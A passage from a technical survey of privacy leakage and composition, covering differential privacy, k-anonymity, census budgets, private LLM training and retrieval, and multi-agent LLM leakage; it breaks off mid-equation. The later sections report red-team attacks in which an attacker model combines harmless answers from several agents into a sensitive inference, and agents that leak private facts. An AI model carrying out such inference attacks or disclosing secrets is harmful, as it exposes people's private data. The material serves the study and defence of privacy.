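A system with small leakage can also be safe in practice. *The Bayes Security Measure* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a coin that either Alice or Bob tosses. It has a tiny chance of landing on its edge, but only when Alice tosses it. If that chance is 2 in 2²⁰, or about one in 524,000, an observer who sees the result can guess who tossed the coin with a probability of one half plus about one in a million. Yet no finite ε covers the coin, because landing on its edge would identify Alice with certainty. The paper argues that a worst-case standard can force designers to protect against negligible risks by adding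 noise that makes the output less useful.

Their alternative measure divides the attacker's probability of error after seeing the output by the probability of error before, and takes the smallest value over all priors. They prove that the worst prior always puts half the probability on each of the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart. The coin scores almost 1, the best possible value. The random-record system scores 1 − 1/n if the secret is one person's bit and the attacker knows the others. If the secret is the whole database, it scores 0, the worst possible value, because any single record distinguishes a database of all zeros from one of all ones.

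Alvim and colleagues suggest that average leakage may suit companies, which can spread the cost of single incidents, while differential privacy reflects the position of an individual, who may be badly harmed by one breach. That reasoning fits the coin better than the random-record system, where every run causes a breach and only the person affected is random.

### Judging each output separately

To get from leakage to ε, one has to stop averaging over outputs. Pointwise maximal leakage does this by assigning each output y the value

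ln (maxₓ C[x, y] / P(y)),

where P(y) is the overall probability of y under the distribution that generated the data. If the noisy bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each report has probability 0.5 and the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If only 5 percent of people have a 1, a report of 1 has probability 0.14 and the ratio is 6.4. As 1s become rarer, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is e^ε.

In any table, a prior concentrated on the row with the smallest entry in a column also pushes P(y) down towards that entry, so the worst case over all priors is the column's largest entry divided by its smallest. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on* (2025) states that, in general, limiting pointwise leakage for every possible data distribution is equivalent to local differential privacy, in which any two values of a person's data count as neighbours. So 3.17 bits is the exact limit for the noisy bit's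 worst single output, although it is much too high for the bit's min-capacity. Issa and colleagues similarly interpret local differential privacy as the largest factor by which any output can raise an attacker's chance of a correct guess, over all distributions of the data.

### Facts about people who did not take part

Both theories limit how much a release changes what an attacker knows, but not how much the attacker knows afterward. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger goal, that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that one could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet this goal.

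Alvim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with salaries. If an attacker knows that a person earns exactly the average salary of the people in a database, publishing that average reveals the person's salary, even if the person is not in the database. Adding noise to the average helps very little. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who earn between $0 and $200,000. One employee's salary can move the average by at most $200, so Laplace noise with a scale of $200 gives ε = 1. The published average is then within $600 of the true one 95 percent of the time, and the attacker learns the person's salary to the same accuracy.

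Min-capacity covers this case because the leakage about any correlated secret cannot exceed the capacity of the release. The formula for Laplace noise gives a capacity of log₂(1 + 200,000/400), or about 9 bits, so the release could make an attacker about 500 times as likely to guess some fact about the outsider. An ε of 1 instead limits the effect of changing one employee's salary, which can multiply the probability of any published figure by at most 2.7.

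Ganta and colleagues, following an idea of Dwork and McSherry, state the guarantee of differential privacy in terms of an attacker's conclusions. Whatever the attacker knows from other sources, these conclusions are nearly the same whether or not a given person's data are included. This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible database by the probability of the output given that database, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Leaving out one person's data changes each output probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and the rescaling by at most another e^ε. The probability of any conclusion about the database therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε), or about 1.22 at ε = 0.1. Ganta and colleagues prove that (ε, δ)-differential privacy also gives a guarantee of this kind.

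### Correlated records

According to Alvim and colleagues, Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that a differentially private release can violate the privacy people expect if the records are correlated. Suppose the ten members of a household are either all infected or all uninfected, and a hospital publishes the number of infected patients with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The attacker knows everyone else's status and considers the two possibilities equally likely.

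| Case | Attacker's chance of guessing a member's status |
|---|---|
| The member's status is unrelated to anyone else's | 52.4% |
| The ten members share one status | 69.7% |
| The ten share one status, but the member withholds their data | 68.1% |

The correlation lets the attacker do much better than the value of ε suggests, because the household's status moves the count by ten instead of one. The usual reply is that the guarantee concerns participation. By taking part, one member raises the attacker's chance of success only from 68.1 to 69.7 percent, and most of what the attacker learns would come from the other nine even if that member stayed out. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) cites Tschantz and colleagues for a version of this reply, in which differential privacy is a causal property that limits the effect of a person's data on the output,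 whatever the data correlate with.

The reply is correct about what the definition promises, but it does little for a household member who wants the infection to stay secret, because that person cannot prevent the disclosure by withholding only their own data. If all ten members withhold their data, the count reveals nothing about them. The relevant choice is therefore the household's, and the guarantee that applies is the group figure of 10 × 0.1 = 1.

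Correlation also means that the attacker who knows the most may not be the most dangerous. The bound of Alvim and colleagues for one person assumes an attacker who knows everybody else's data, and *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* describes the same assumption behind a definition based on mutual information. In the household, however, anyone who knows the status of the other nine already knows that of the tenth, so that attacker learns nothing new from the release, while one who knows less can learn more.

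*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* argues that meaningful limits on inference are still possible against a large class of attackers, whatever their beliefs. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on* explains that a release with pointwise leakage of at most ε does not disclose any feature of the data whose min-entropy exceeds ε. Min-entropy here is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the feature's most likely value. For example, if a feature has 1,000 equally likely values and the leakage is at most 2, no output can raise the probability of any value above 0.74 percent.

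These limits depend on the distribution of the data, so a designer has to know something about it. They also give little protection to features with one very common value. If 99.9 percent of people don't have a disease, the min-entropy is only 0.001, and a release that leaks more than that may reveal that a particular person doesn't have it.

### Releases missing from the budget

A privacy budget covers only the releases recorded in it. If five organisations each publish statistics about the same person with ε = 1, each budget shows a loss of 1, but the person's total is 5. This raises the bound on the probability ratio, e^ε, from about 2.7 to about 148. If a sixth organisation publishes that person's exact data, no finite total exists. Ganta and colleagues point out that it is increasingly difficult to keep track of every organisation that publishes data about someone.

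Differential privacy still helps here, because the limit on each release holds whatever the attacker has learned elsewhere. An organisation can therefore design its releases without knowing about other releases, which Ganta and colleagues consider a major advantage. But its ε limits only what its own releases add. If outside data have already multiplied an attacker's odds by 100, a release with ε = 1 can raise that factor to about 270, and the organisation's privacy budget would account for only the last factor of 2.7.

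The privacy budget does not count every loss, even within one organisation. A program that takes slightly longer for each matching record reveals the exact count through its response time, however much noise it adds to the answer. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, notes that the usual view of differential privacy does not explicitly account for such side channels, or for an attacker's knowledge of the structure of a social network. It describes two ways to extend the definition. One permits a certain amount of additional leakage, and the other forbids the procedure to reveal more than some function the designer considers safe to publish. Both require the designer to identify the extra information first, so neither protects against unnoticed leaks.

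Two systems can also add the same noise by accident, with the same result as when the insurer added one error to both of its answers. Suppose a hospital's public dashboard and its research portal start their random number generators from the same seed. The dashboard reports the number of patients with diabetes, and the portal reports the number of those under 90. Each answer has ε = 0.1, so the total recorded in the budget is 0.2, but the difference between the answers is the exact number of diabetic patients aged 90 or over. Neither a list of ε values nor a list of separately measured min-capacities would reveal the mistake.

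### Tables that are anonymous one at a time

Some older definitions of privacy have no composition theorem. The best known is k-anonymity, which applies to published tables of individual records. The publisher keeps sensitive values, such as medical conditions, exact, but makes the columns that outsiders might know, such as age and postcode, less precise until every record matches at least k − 1 others in those columns. For example, an age of 28 might become "under 30".

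Ganta and colleagues show how two such tables can fail to protect a patient when combined. Alice is 28 and has recently visited two hospitals in her city. Her employer knows this and her postcode, so they can find the group that contains her record in each hospital's table.

| Table | Conditions in Alice's group |
|---|---|
| First hospital, k = 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) |
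| Second hospital, k = 6 | AIDS, tuberculosis (two patients), flu, cancer (two patients) |

Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns why Alice went to hospital. Ganta and colleagues call this an intersection attack. Increasing k does not rule it out, because two groups of any size can share just one condition. So no formula can combine the two values of k into a guaranteed k for both tables together.

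Calculating min-capacity would have shown how little a single table hides. Suppose a group consists of four people, each with one of 247 possible occupations, and the grouping doesn't depend on occupation. The secret is each person's occupation, which takes 31.8 bits in total. Publishing the list of occupations without names hides only who has which one, and four people can match four occupations in at most 24 ways, so the list leaks about 27.2 bits. For two lists, the composition theorem adds the two leakages and gives an upper bound of 54 bits. That is more than the entire secret, so the theorem guarantees no protection.

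Ganta and colleagues measured the attack's effect on two real census datasets, with occupation as the sensitive value. They drew two random samples from each dataset, with 5,000 people in common. They anonymised the samples independently, then intersected the groups for each of the 5,000. With k = 5, they found the following.

| | Adult dataset | IPUMS dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 30,162 | 70,187 |
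| Possible occupations | 14 | 247 |
| Attack leaves one occupation | about 12% | about 60% |
| Attack leaves at most four occupations | over 60% | about 95% |

The figures for a single remaining occupation are the most informative, because the last row includes anyone with four or fewer possible occupations left, and a group of five people may have had that few from the start. Ganta and colleagues also assume that the attacker can always find the right group. This is certain for some anonymisation methods, but for one that publishes each group's average values, choosing the group with the closest averages was correct for about 70 percent of people.

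Larger values of k made the attack less successful. The Adult dataset's short list of 14 occupations also weakened it, because large groups often contained most of the occupations and their intersections remained large. The attack's success generally depended on how evenly people were spread over the possible values, as measured by Shannon entropy, and the number of values was a poor guide. When Ganta and colleagues replaced occupation in the IPUMS data with industry, which has fewer possible values (145), the attack removed more anonymity.

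Two stricter definitions reduced the damage but still left many people exposed. ℓ-diversity requires a varied mix of sensitive values in every group, but two varied groups can still have only one value in common. t-closeness requires each group's mix to resemble that of the whole table. Both also made the tables much less informative. In the IPUMS data with k = 10, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity, about 450 under ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5, and nearly 1,300 under t-closeness with t = 0.4.

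Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the definitions, which were not designed for independent releases about the same people. But publishers cannot stop others from making such releases. In tests with two, three and four tables, each additional table exposed more people when k was small but made little difference when k was large.

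## Keeping a privacy budget in practice

Before an organisation can apply a composition theorem, it has to decide what counts as one unit of data, how long the budget lasts, who may spend it and what happens when it runs out. Depending on these choices, two systems with the same ε can protect people very differently.

### Units, periods and resets

The unit of protection is whatever may differ between two neighbouring datasets. Suppose a hospital treats one visit as the unit and publishes statistics with ε = 0.5. A patient with twelve visits then has a weaker guarantee, with ε = 12 × 0.5 = 6. The hospital could make the patient the unit instead, but it would have to limit how many visits each patient contributes and add more noise to its counts of visits.

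If several analysts have separate privacy budgets for the same records, each patient's privacy losses add up, just as they do across separate organisations. A single shared budget limits the total, but the first analyst can use all of it.

When a privacy budget renews, the total permitted loss keeps growing, as it did in Apple's collection of usage statistics. Devices add noise to data such as emoji use before sending them to the company. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the software and found that each item sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 per day across four kinds of data (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Because the allowance renewed daily, the permitted loss grew by 16 each day after the user opted in, reaching 5,840 after a year.

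Such resets are legitimate if the privacy unit is one day's data, because each unit affects only that day's releases. If the unit is a person, the losses add up across days without limit. This matters most for facts that don't change. If a device reports an unchanging bit once a day with fresh noise and ε = 1, the majority value in a month's reports is correct 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a single report. The device can avoid this by drawing the noise once and resending the same report, which adds no privacy loss. Combining the reports also requires linking them to one device. A company can make this harder by discarding identifiers, but users then have to trust it to do so.

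A stated ε is therefore hard to interpret without its unit and period. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. No positive ε supports that promise, since ε only limits how far the odds can move. NIST's final guidelines, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), are meant to help organisations assess such claims. They also describe common mistakes, called "privacy hazards".

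### How the 2020 Census divided its budget

The US Census Bureau protected earlier censuses partly by swapping the records of similar households in nearby areas, and it kept the details secret. For the 2020 census, it used differential privacy and published the settings. The Census Bureau (2021) announced a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts. It allotted 17.14 to the file on people and 2.47 to the file on housing units.

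A committee of Bureau officials set these figures after several rounds of tests. According to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), the first four test products used budgets of 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing, and the next used 10.3 and 1.9. Data users then asked for more accurate counts of towns, tribal areas and racial groups, and the committee raised the total from 12.2 to 19.61. This increase multiplied e^ε, the largest probability ratio the guarantee allows, by about 1,650.

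The Bureau did its accounting with ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. According to the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), the people file had ρ = 2.56, which corresponds to ε = 17.14 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the housing file had ρ = 0.07. The headline figure of 19.61 is the sum of the two files' ε values. Adding the ρ values first gives 2.63, which converts to an ε of only about 17.4 at the same δ.

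The Bureau divided the 2.56 among six geographic levels and then among the queries at each level.

| Level | Share of ρ | Query with the largest share at that level |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3% | Full cross-tabulation (78%) |
| State | 35% | Total population (92%) |
| County | 11% | Total population (76%) |
| Tract | 17% | Race by Hispanic origin (47%) |
| Block group | 31% | Total population (42%) |
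| Block | 4% | Full cross-tabulation (96%) |

The full cross-tabulation has 2,016 cells, which combine race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of residence. The Bureau published state totals without noise, so the state-level share of the privacy budget for total population went to tribal areas and the rest of each state that contains them.

Because the state totals were exact, adding one person to a state always changes its published total, so no finite ε applies to a person's presence in the state. The guarantee can apply only to pairs of datasets with the same totals, such as two that differ in one resident's block or race. Each block's counts of housing units and occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories, were also exact.

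Moving a person from one area to another changes two counts by 1 each, so Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 1/√ρ. This is about 2 people for a county's total population. For a block's total it is about 89, because that query received almost none of the privacy budget, while each cell of the block's full cross-tabulation has noise of about 3. The Bureau's software then combined the noisy measurements from all levels and adjusted them so that the published counts were whole, nonnegative and consistent. This adjustment used only the noisy measurements and exact totals, so it caused no further privacy loss. It did not make the people file consistent with the housing file, so some small areas appear to have more occupied homes than residents. The Bureau advises users to combine blocks into larger areas.

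According to the Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products*, overall protection depends on the combined ρ of every release from the 2020 Census, so tables published after the redistricting data add to the total. The next census will collect new data, but many people's race and date of birth will be the same, so a new budget every ten years does not erase earlier privacy losses.

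### The 2026 ban on noise

Current policy bars the Bureau from using such a budget for new products. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, forbids adding random values to any of the Bureau's statistical products. The preferred method is coarsening (publishing less detail), and the order permits suppression (withholding figures) as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that published 2020 data stand and that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 Census in mid-2027.

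The department argues that noise undermined confidence in its statistics. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, replies that coarsening will drastically reduce detail. He adds that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting redistricting data unusable.

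The change also leaves the Bureau with no way to add up privacy losses. A rounded count has no finite ε, because one person's data can determine which rounded value is published. Observers can also combine coarse tables, for example by subtracting counts for overlapping age ranges to get the count for a single year of age. As with k-anonymous tables, no formula combines the protection of each table into an overall guarantee, so the Bureau would have to check overlapping tables against one another.

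### Training a language model privately

A language model learns in many small steps, each adjusting its parameters to fit a batch of text. In private training, the program calculates each text sequence's contribution to a step separately, shrinks any contribution above a fixed size, and adds Gaussian noise to the total. Each step is one release, and the whole run is an adaptive composition because every step starts from the noisy result of the last.

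*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from the start. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the largest allowed contribution. If every sequence took part in every step, each step would have a Gaussian privacy parameter μ of 1/0.614, or 1.63. The squares of μ add across steps, so the total after 100,000 steps would be 1.63 × √100,000, or about 515, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

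Random sampling keeps the combined privacy loss low. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. A given sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch, so it takes part in about four steps over the whole run, and an observer doesn't know which ones. Google calculated the combined loss numerically and obtained ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The calculation is valid only if the software samples as the theory assumes, so it draws sequences at random and then pads or cuts each batch to a fixed size.

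The budget is spent once training ends. Answers from the finished model are post-processing, so anyone can download it and ask it any number of questions without increasing the privacy loss for the training data.

The unit of protection is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is much narrower than all of a person's data. A long document can fill several sequences. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted repeated sequences as separate units. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the group formula raises ε to 14 and δ to about 0.00002. A fact that appears on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful guarantee. Google also used an existing tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) that was not itself private.

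The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores with those of Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of similar size, and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap is largest on general knowledge, as expected, because limiting each sequence's influence makes rarely mentioned facts hard to learn. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in longer answers. On science questions, VaultGemma's average factual accuracy was 39.5 percent, compared with 50.4 for Gemma 3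 and 39.1 for GPT-2. Privacy may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

### Answering questions from private documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers questions using documents that were not in its training data. For each question, the system searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. If the documents are private, each answer is a new release with its own privacy loss, because the system consults them again every time.

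*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for answering a single question. The method uses privacy budget only for the words of an answer that need the private documents, and the ordinary model produces the rest. At an ε of about 10, it gave better answers than a model without documents. Simply adding up the ε for 100 questions would give a total of about 1,000.

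*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each document its own budget. Its first algorithm, MURAG, sets a relevance threshold in advance. For each question, it deducts budget only from documents that score above the threshold, passes the most relevant of them to a private single-question method, and withdraws any document whose budget has run out. Whether a document clears the threshold depends only on its own score, so adding or removing one document does not change how much budget the others use. A privacy filter for each document guarantees that its total privacy loss stays within its budget.

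The main experiments used the strictest setting, in which each document could serve only one question. Each question could therefore use the full total ε of 10, but only on documents that no earlier question had used. This suits unrelated questions. In two standard sets of 100 questions, with 20 million Wikipedia documents to search, most documents were relevant to only one or two questions. With three language models, the method at ε = 10 usually beat answering without documents, whereas adding up single-question losses required an ε above 1,000 for similar accuracy. *Beyond Per-Question Privacy*, an abstract by Wu, Wang and Wang for a three-author version of the work, likewise compares ε = 10 with ε = 1,000 for 100 questions.

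Related questions use up the privacy budgets of the same documents. A fixed threshold makes this worse, because it may use up budget for many documents that the system never uses. The second algorithm, MURAG-ADA, sorts documents into bands by relevance and publishes noisy counts from the top band down until it has enough documents. It deducts budget only from the documents in those bands. On 400 linked questions, the share of retrieved documents that were truly among the 50 most relevant rose from 17.6 to 40.7 percent, and the answers improved. On unrelated questions, MURAG did better overall because it did not use any budget on the counts.

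Two obvious alternatives failed. Answering each question from a random sample of the collection left out too many of the few relevant documents. A private synthetic copy of the collection kept its general style but not its facts, and using it often gave worse answers than using no documents, even at ε = 200.

If a user asks the same question repeatedly, only the first answer may be good, because it uses up the relevant documents' privacy budget. A careless or hostile user could therefore spoil the service for others. Letting each document serve five questions improves the answers but multiplies the total ε by five. Wu and colleagues suggest adding earlier answers to the collection as new documents, which uses no extra budget because those answers are already private. The guarantee also covers only one document, so a patient with ten documents in a medical collection could have a total ε of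 100.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduces what each answer has to reveal. The model drafts responses from the private documents, and the system privately selects the most frequent keywords in those drafts. It then adds only those keywords to the final prompt, so the length of the answer doesn't affect the privacy loss. Each new question still needs its own private selection.

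### Whether a large ε means anything

Critics of large budgets point to how much the formula lets an attacker learn. At ε = 10, an output can multiply an attacker's odds by about 22,000, enough to raise a 1 percent suspicion to 99.6 percent confidence. At the census figure of 19.61, the factor is about 330 million. A guarantee that permits near-certainty offers little assurance by itself, and the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that the protection actually achieved at such values is "harder to know".

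Defenders reply that real attacks fall far short of the bound. Wu and colleagues tested an attack that asks 30 tailored questions to find out whether a collection of medical conversations contains a particular document. They measured how often the attack ranks a document from the collection above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5, and ε = 10 would permit a score of 0.99995. The attack scored about 0.5 against both of their algorithms. However, it scored only about 0.6 against a system with no protection, so the test could show little difference between protected and unprotected systems. The strict setting also used each document for at most one of the 30 questions, which may have stopped the attack regardless of the noise.

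Google likewise prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. The model did not reproduce the next 50 tokens of any passage, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some. VaultGemma was trained with ε = 2, so this result is only weak evidence about much larger values of ε.

The way a privacy budget is divided can be a good reason to expect less harm than its total suggests. Suppose an attacker knows everything about a person in the census except which of two blocks in the same block group they live in. Moving the person between those blocks changes no count at any higher level, so only the block-level share of the budget applies. That share is ρ = 0.103, or an ε of about 2.9, compared with 17.14 for the whole budget. The argument is weaker for race, because changing a person's race alters counts at every level.

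Measured attacks also give only a lower limit on how much a system leaks. If an attack detects 45 percent of the people in a dataset and wrongly flags 5 percent of those outside it, the true ε is at least ln(45/5), or about 2.20, when δ is negligible. An attack that does no better than chance gives a lower limit of zero, which is compatible with any ε. A stronger attack may succeed later against data that are already public.

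## Leakage through groups of language-model agents

Every privacy budget described so far relies on deliberately designed noise, so the privacy loss of each release can be calculated. Groups of language-model agents usually have no such noise. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often by searching files, running other software or exchanging messages with other agents. A company might use one agent for customer accounts, another for purchases and a third for insurance claims, each with its own records. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, lists leakage through combined answers as one of the two least-protected risks.

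### Combining harmless answers

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured this risk in 119 artificial scenarios. Several "defender" agents hold separate tables, and a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining entries from more than one table. In one illustration, three agents' tables link customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to health conditions in insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart.

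The customer number plays the same role as the coin toss in the exclusive-or example. Someone who learns only that John is customer 417 learns nothing about his purchases, and someone who learns only that customer 417 bought a blood pressure monitor learns almost nothing about John. Someone who learns both knows that John bought the monitor. An agent that checks only its own answer will not detect this leak.

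The attacker in these tests was a language model, Qwen3-32B. It was given a correct plan for combining the agents' answers, so it could fail only in carrying out the plan. Each sensitive scenario had a harmless counterpart that also required answers from several agents, so that a defence could not score well by refusing everything.

In the baseline, each defender reasons step by step about its own data. Patil and colleagues proposed two defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, a defender estimates what the questioner already knows and refuses queries that would help complete a sensitive inference. In the "collaborative consensus" defence, the defenders share their histories of questions and answers, but not their tables, and vote on each query, which is blocked if any defender votes to block it. In "self-voting", included for comparison, a single defender votes several times without seeing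 the other agents' histories. The table gives percentages of scenarios, and the last column shows pairs in which the attack failed and the harmless request succeeded.

| Defender model | Defence | Attack failed | Harmless request succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 31.1 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| | Theory of mind | 88.8 | 57.1 | 49.0 |
| | Self-voting | 97.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| | Collaborative consensus | 86.5 | 70.2 | 52.9 |
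| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baseline | 34.1 | 65.9 | 20.5 |
| | Theory of mind | 96.6 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| | Self-voting | 92.7 | 61.0 | 56.1 |
| | Collaborative consensus | 89.9 | 69.7 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 70.5 | 63.6 | 44.3 |
| | Theory of mind | 94.2 | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| | Self-voting | 81.1 | 65.6 | 52.2 |
| | Collaborative consensus | 88.0 | 66.3 | 57.8 |

Both defences stop most attacks. Theory of mind lowers Qwen's and Gemini's scores on harmless requests by 12 or 13 points, while collaborative consensus doesn't lower them. Patil and colleagues conclude that collaboration gives the best balance, but the last column supports this only for Gemini. Self-voting does better with Qwen, and theory of mind with GPT-5. Some of the benefit of collaboration may therefore come from taking several votes, any of which can block, and not from sharing histories.

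A defender is right to consider past queries, since composition theorems require each release to be safe given everything the observer has already seen. But models differ in how well they use that history. When Patil and colleagues gave the baseline defenders a list of sensitive combinations and the query history, GPT-5 stopped 92.1 percent of attacks and Qwen only 29.8 percent. Both of the proposed defences also depend on that list, so somebody has to foresee which combinations are dangerous. These percentages describe one attacker following a fixed plan. They are not bounds, because another attacker might choose its questions in response to refusals.

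### Secrets that a task depends on

Agents also leak when nobody is attacking them. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 negotiations, such as agreeing on a budget for a renewable energy project. In each negotiation, three to seven agents represent different parties. Each agent has some facts it may share and others it should keep private, and the private facts affect which deals are acceptable. The agents have up to ten rounds to accept a common proposal. Another model, GPT-5, then reads the conversation and judges whether each private fact can be inferred from it.

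| Model | Private facts leaked when the agents had to work out what was private (%) | Private facts leaked when instructions listed what was private (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4 | 56.0 |

Explicit instructions helped only a little. Most of the leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. With explicit instructions, the agents fully disclosed between 5 and 10.5 percent of the private facts, depending on the model. Composition makes hints worse, and Juneja and colleagues found that total leakage grew over the rounds, with GPT-4, Gemini and Claude leaking much of it by the second or third. Negotiations with more leakage tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements, but even so the agents rarely reached agreement. With explicit instructions, GPT-4 reached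 agreement most often, in 9.2 percent of negotiations. All these models are now at least a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the design of the negotiations puts privacy in conflict with the task.

An agent's leakage can also depend on how other agents behave. *Got a Secret?* describes a simulated social network in which thousands of agents interact over a simulated month. OpenAI models had a privacy violation rate of 45.30 percent in the simulation, compared with 19.95 percent on an earlier single-turn test, but the comparison is rough because the tests differ in more than their social setting. Within the simulation, agents were eight times more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing others do so, which is stronger evidence. It is therefore unsafe to add up leakage figures from agents tested alone, because adaptive composition needs a figure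 that holds for every history the agent might see.

### When mutual information adds up

Trained models have no convenient formula for their output probabilities, so researchers who want a formal account of agents have turned to mutual information, which they can estimate from samples. Write I(U; V) for the mutual information between U and V, and I(U; V | W) for its value when W is already known, averaged over the values of W. For a secret S and two releases, the chain rule is

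I(S; O₁, O₂) = I(S; O₁) + I(S; O₂ | O₁).

This equation is exact, so the terms add up to the total leakage if one measures each release given the earlier ones. Replacing the last term with I(S; O₂), which is easier to measure, can make the total wrong.

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, list two standard facts that show when the replacement is safe. If O₁ and O₂ are independent once S is fixed, knowing O₁ cannot increase what O₂ reveals about S, so the sum is an upper bound, as it was for independent channels. If O₁ is independent of S, knowing O₁ cannot decrease what O₂ reveals about S. Their example of the second case is an encrypted value published with its random key, which works like the exclusive-or pair.

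A similar failure can occur when the secret is only part of the data, because two releases may both depend on the rest of the data, which then acts like a shared key. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) studies definitions in which the designer chooses which facts count as secret. It notes that separately measured guarantees do not always compose when those facts leave part of the database unspecified.

### A bound that doubles with each agent

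Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply mutual information to agents that work in sequence. Agent i receives the previous agent's output O_(i−1), a public or task-related input D_i and its own secret S_i, such as a confidential policy, and produces an output O_i. The attacker sees only the final output, O_N. The local leakage of each agent is what its output reveals about its own secret, and a designer limits it to I(O_i; S_i) ≤ ε_i. (This ε is an amount of information and not the parameter of differential privacy.)

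Asif and Mohammadi Amiri assume that the secrets are independent and that earlier secrets can affect later outputs only through the messages passed along the sequence. They prove that

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) ε_i.

Under this bound, each additional agent doubles the weight of every earlier leak. If every local limit is ε, the total is (2^N − 1)ε. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that local limits cannot control the leakage from a long sequence of agents and that the earliest agents need the strictest limits.

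The theorem is correct, but the same assumptions give a much smaller bound. Apply the chain rule to the last agent's secret first:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_(N−1) | S_N).

The first term is at most ε_N. In the second term, S_N is known, so the last agent does nothing but process the message O_(N−1), using inputs unrelated to the earlier secrets. Processing cannot add information about those secrets, so the second term is at most I(O_(N−1); S₁, …, S_(N−1) | S_N). The last agent's secret is also independent of everything that happened before it, so knowing S_N makes no difference to this quantity. What remains is I(O_(N−1); S₁, …, S_(N−1)), the total leakage of the same sequence without its last agent. Repeating the argument down to the first agent gives

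I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N.

The table shows the difference when every agent has a limit of 0.1 bits.

| Agents | Bound with doubling (bits) | Plain sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 102.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 104,857.5 | 2.0 |

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri already prove the step about processing as a lemma. The doubling comes from the order in which they split the total. With two agents, they start from

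I(O₂; S₁) + I(O₂; S₂ | S₁).

They bound the first term by ε₁ and the second by ε₂ + ε₁, which counts the first agent's leak twice. But the second term is exactly

I(O₂; S₂) + I(O₂; S₁ | S₂) − I(O₂; S₁),

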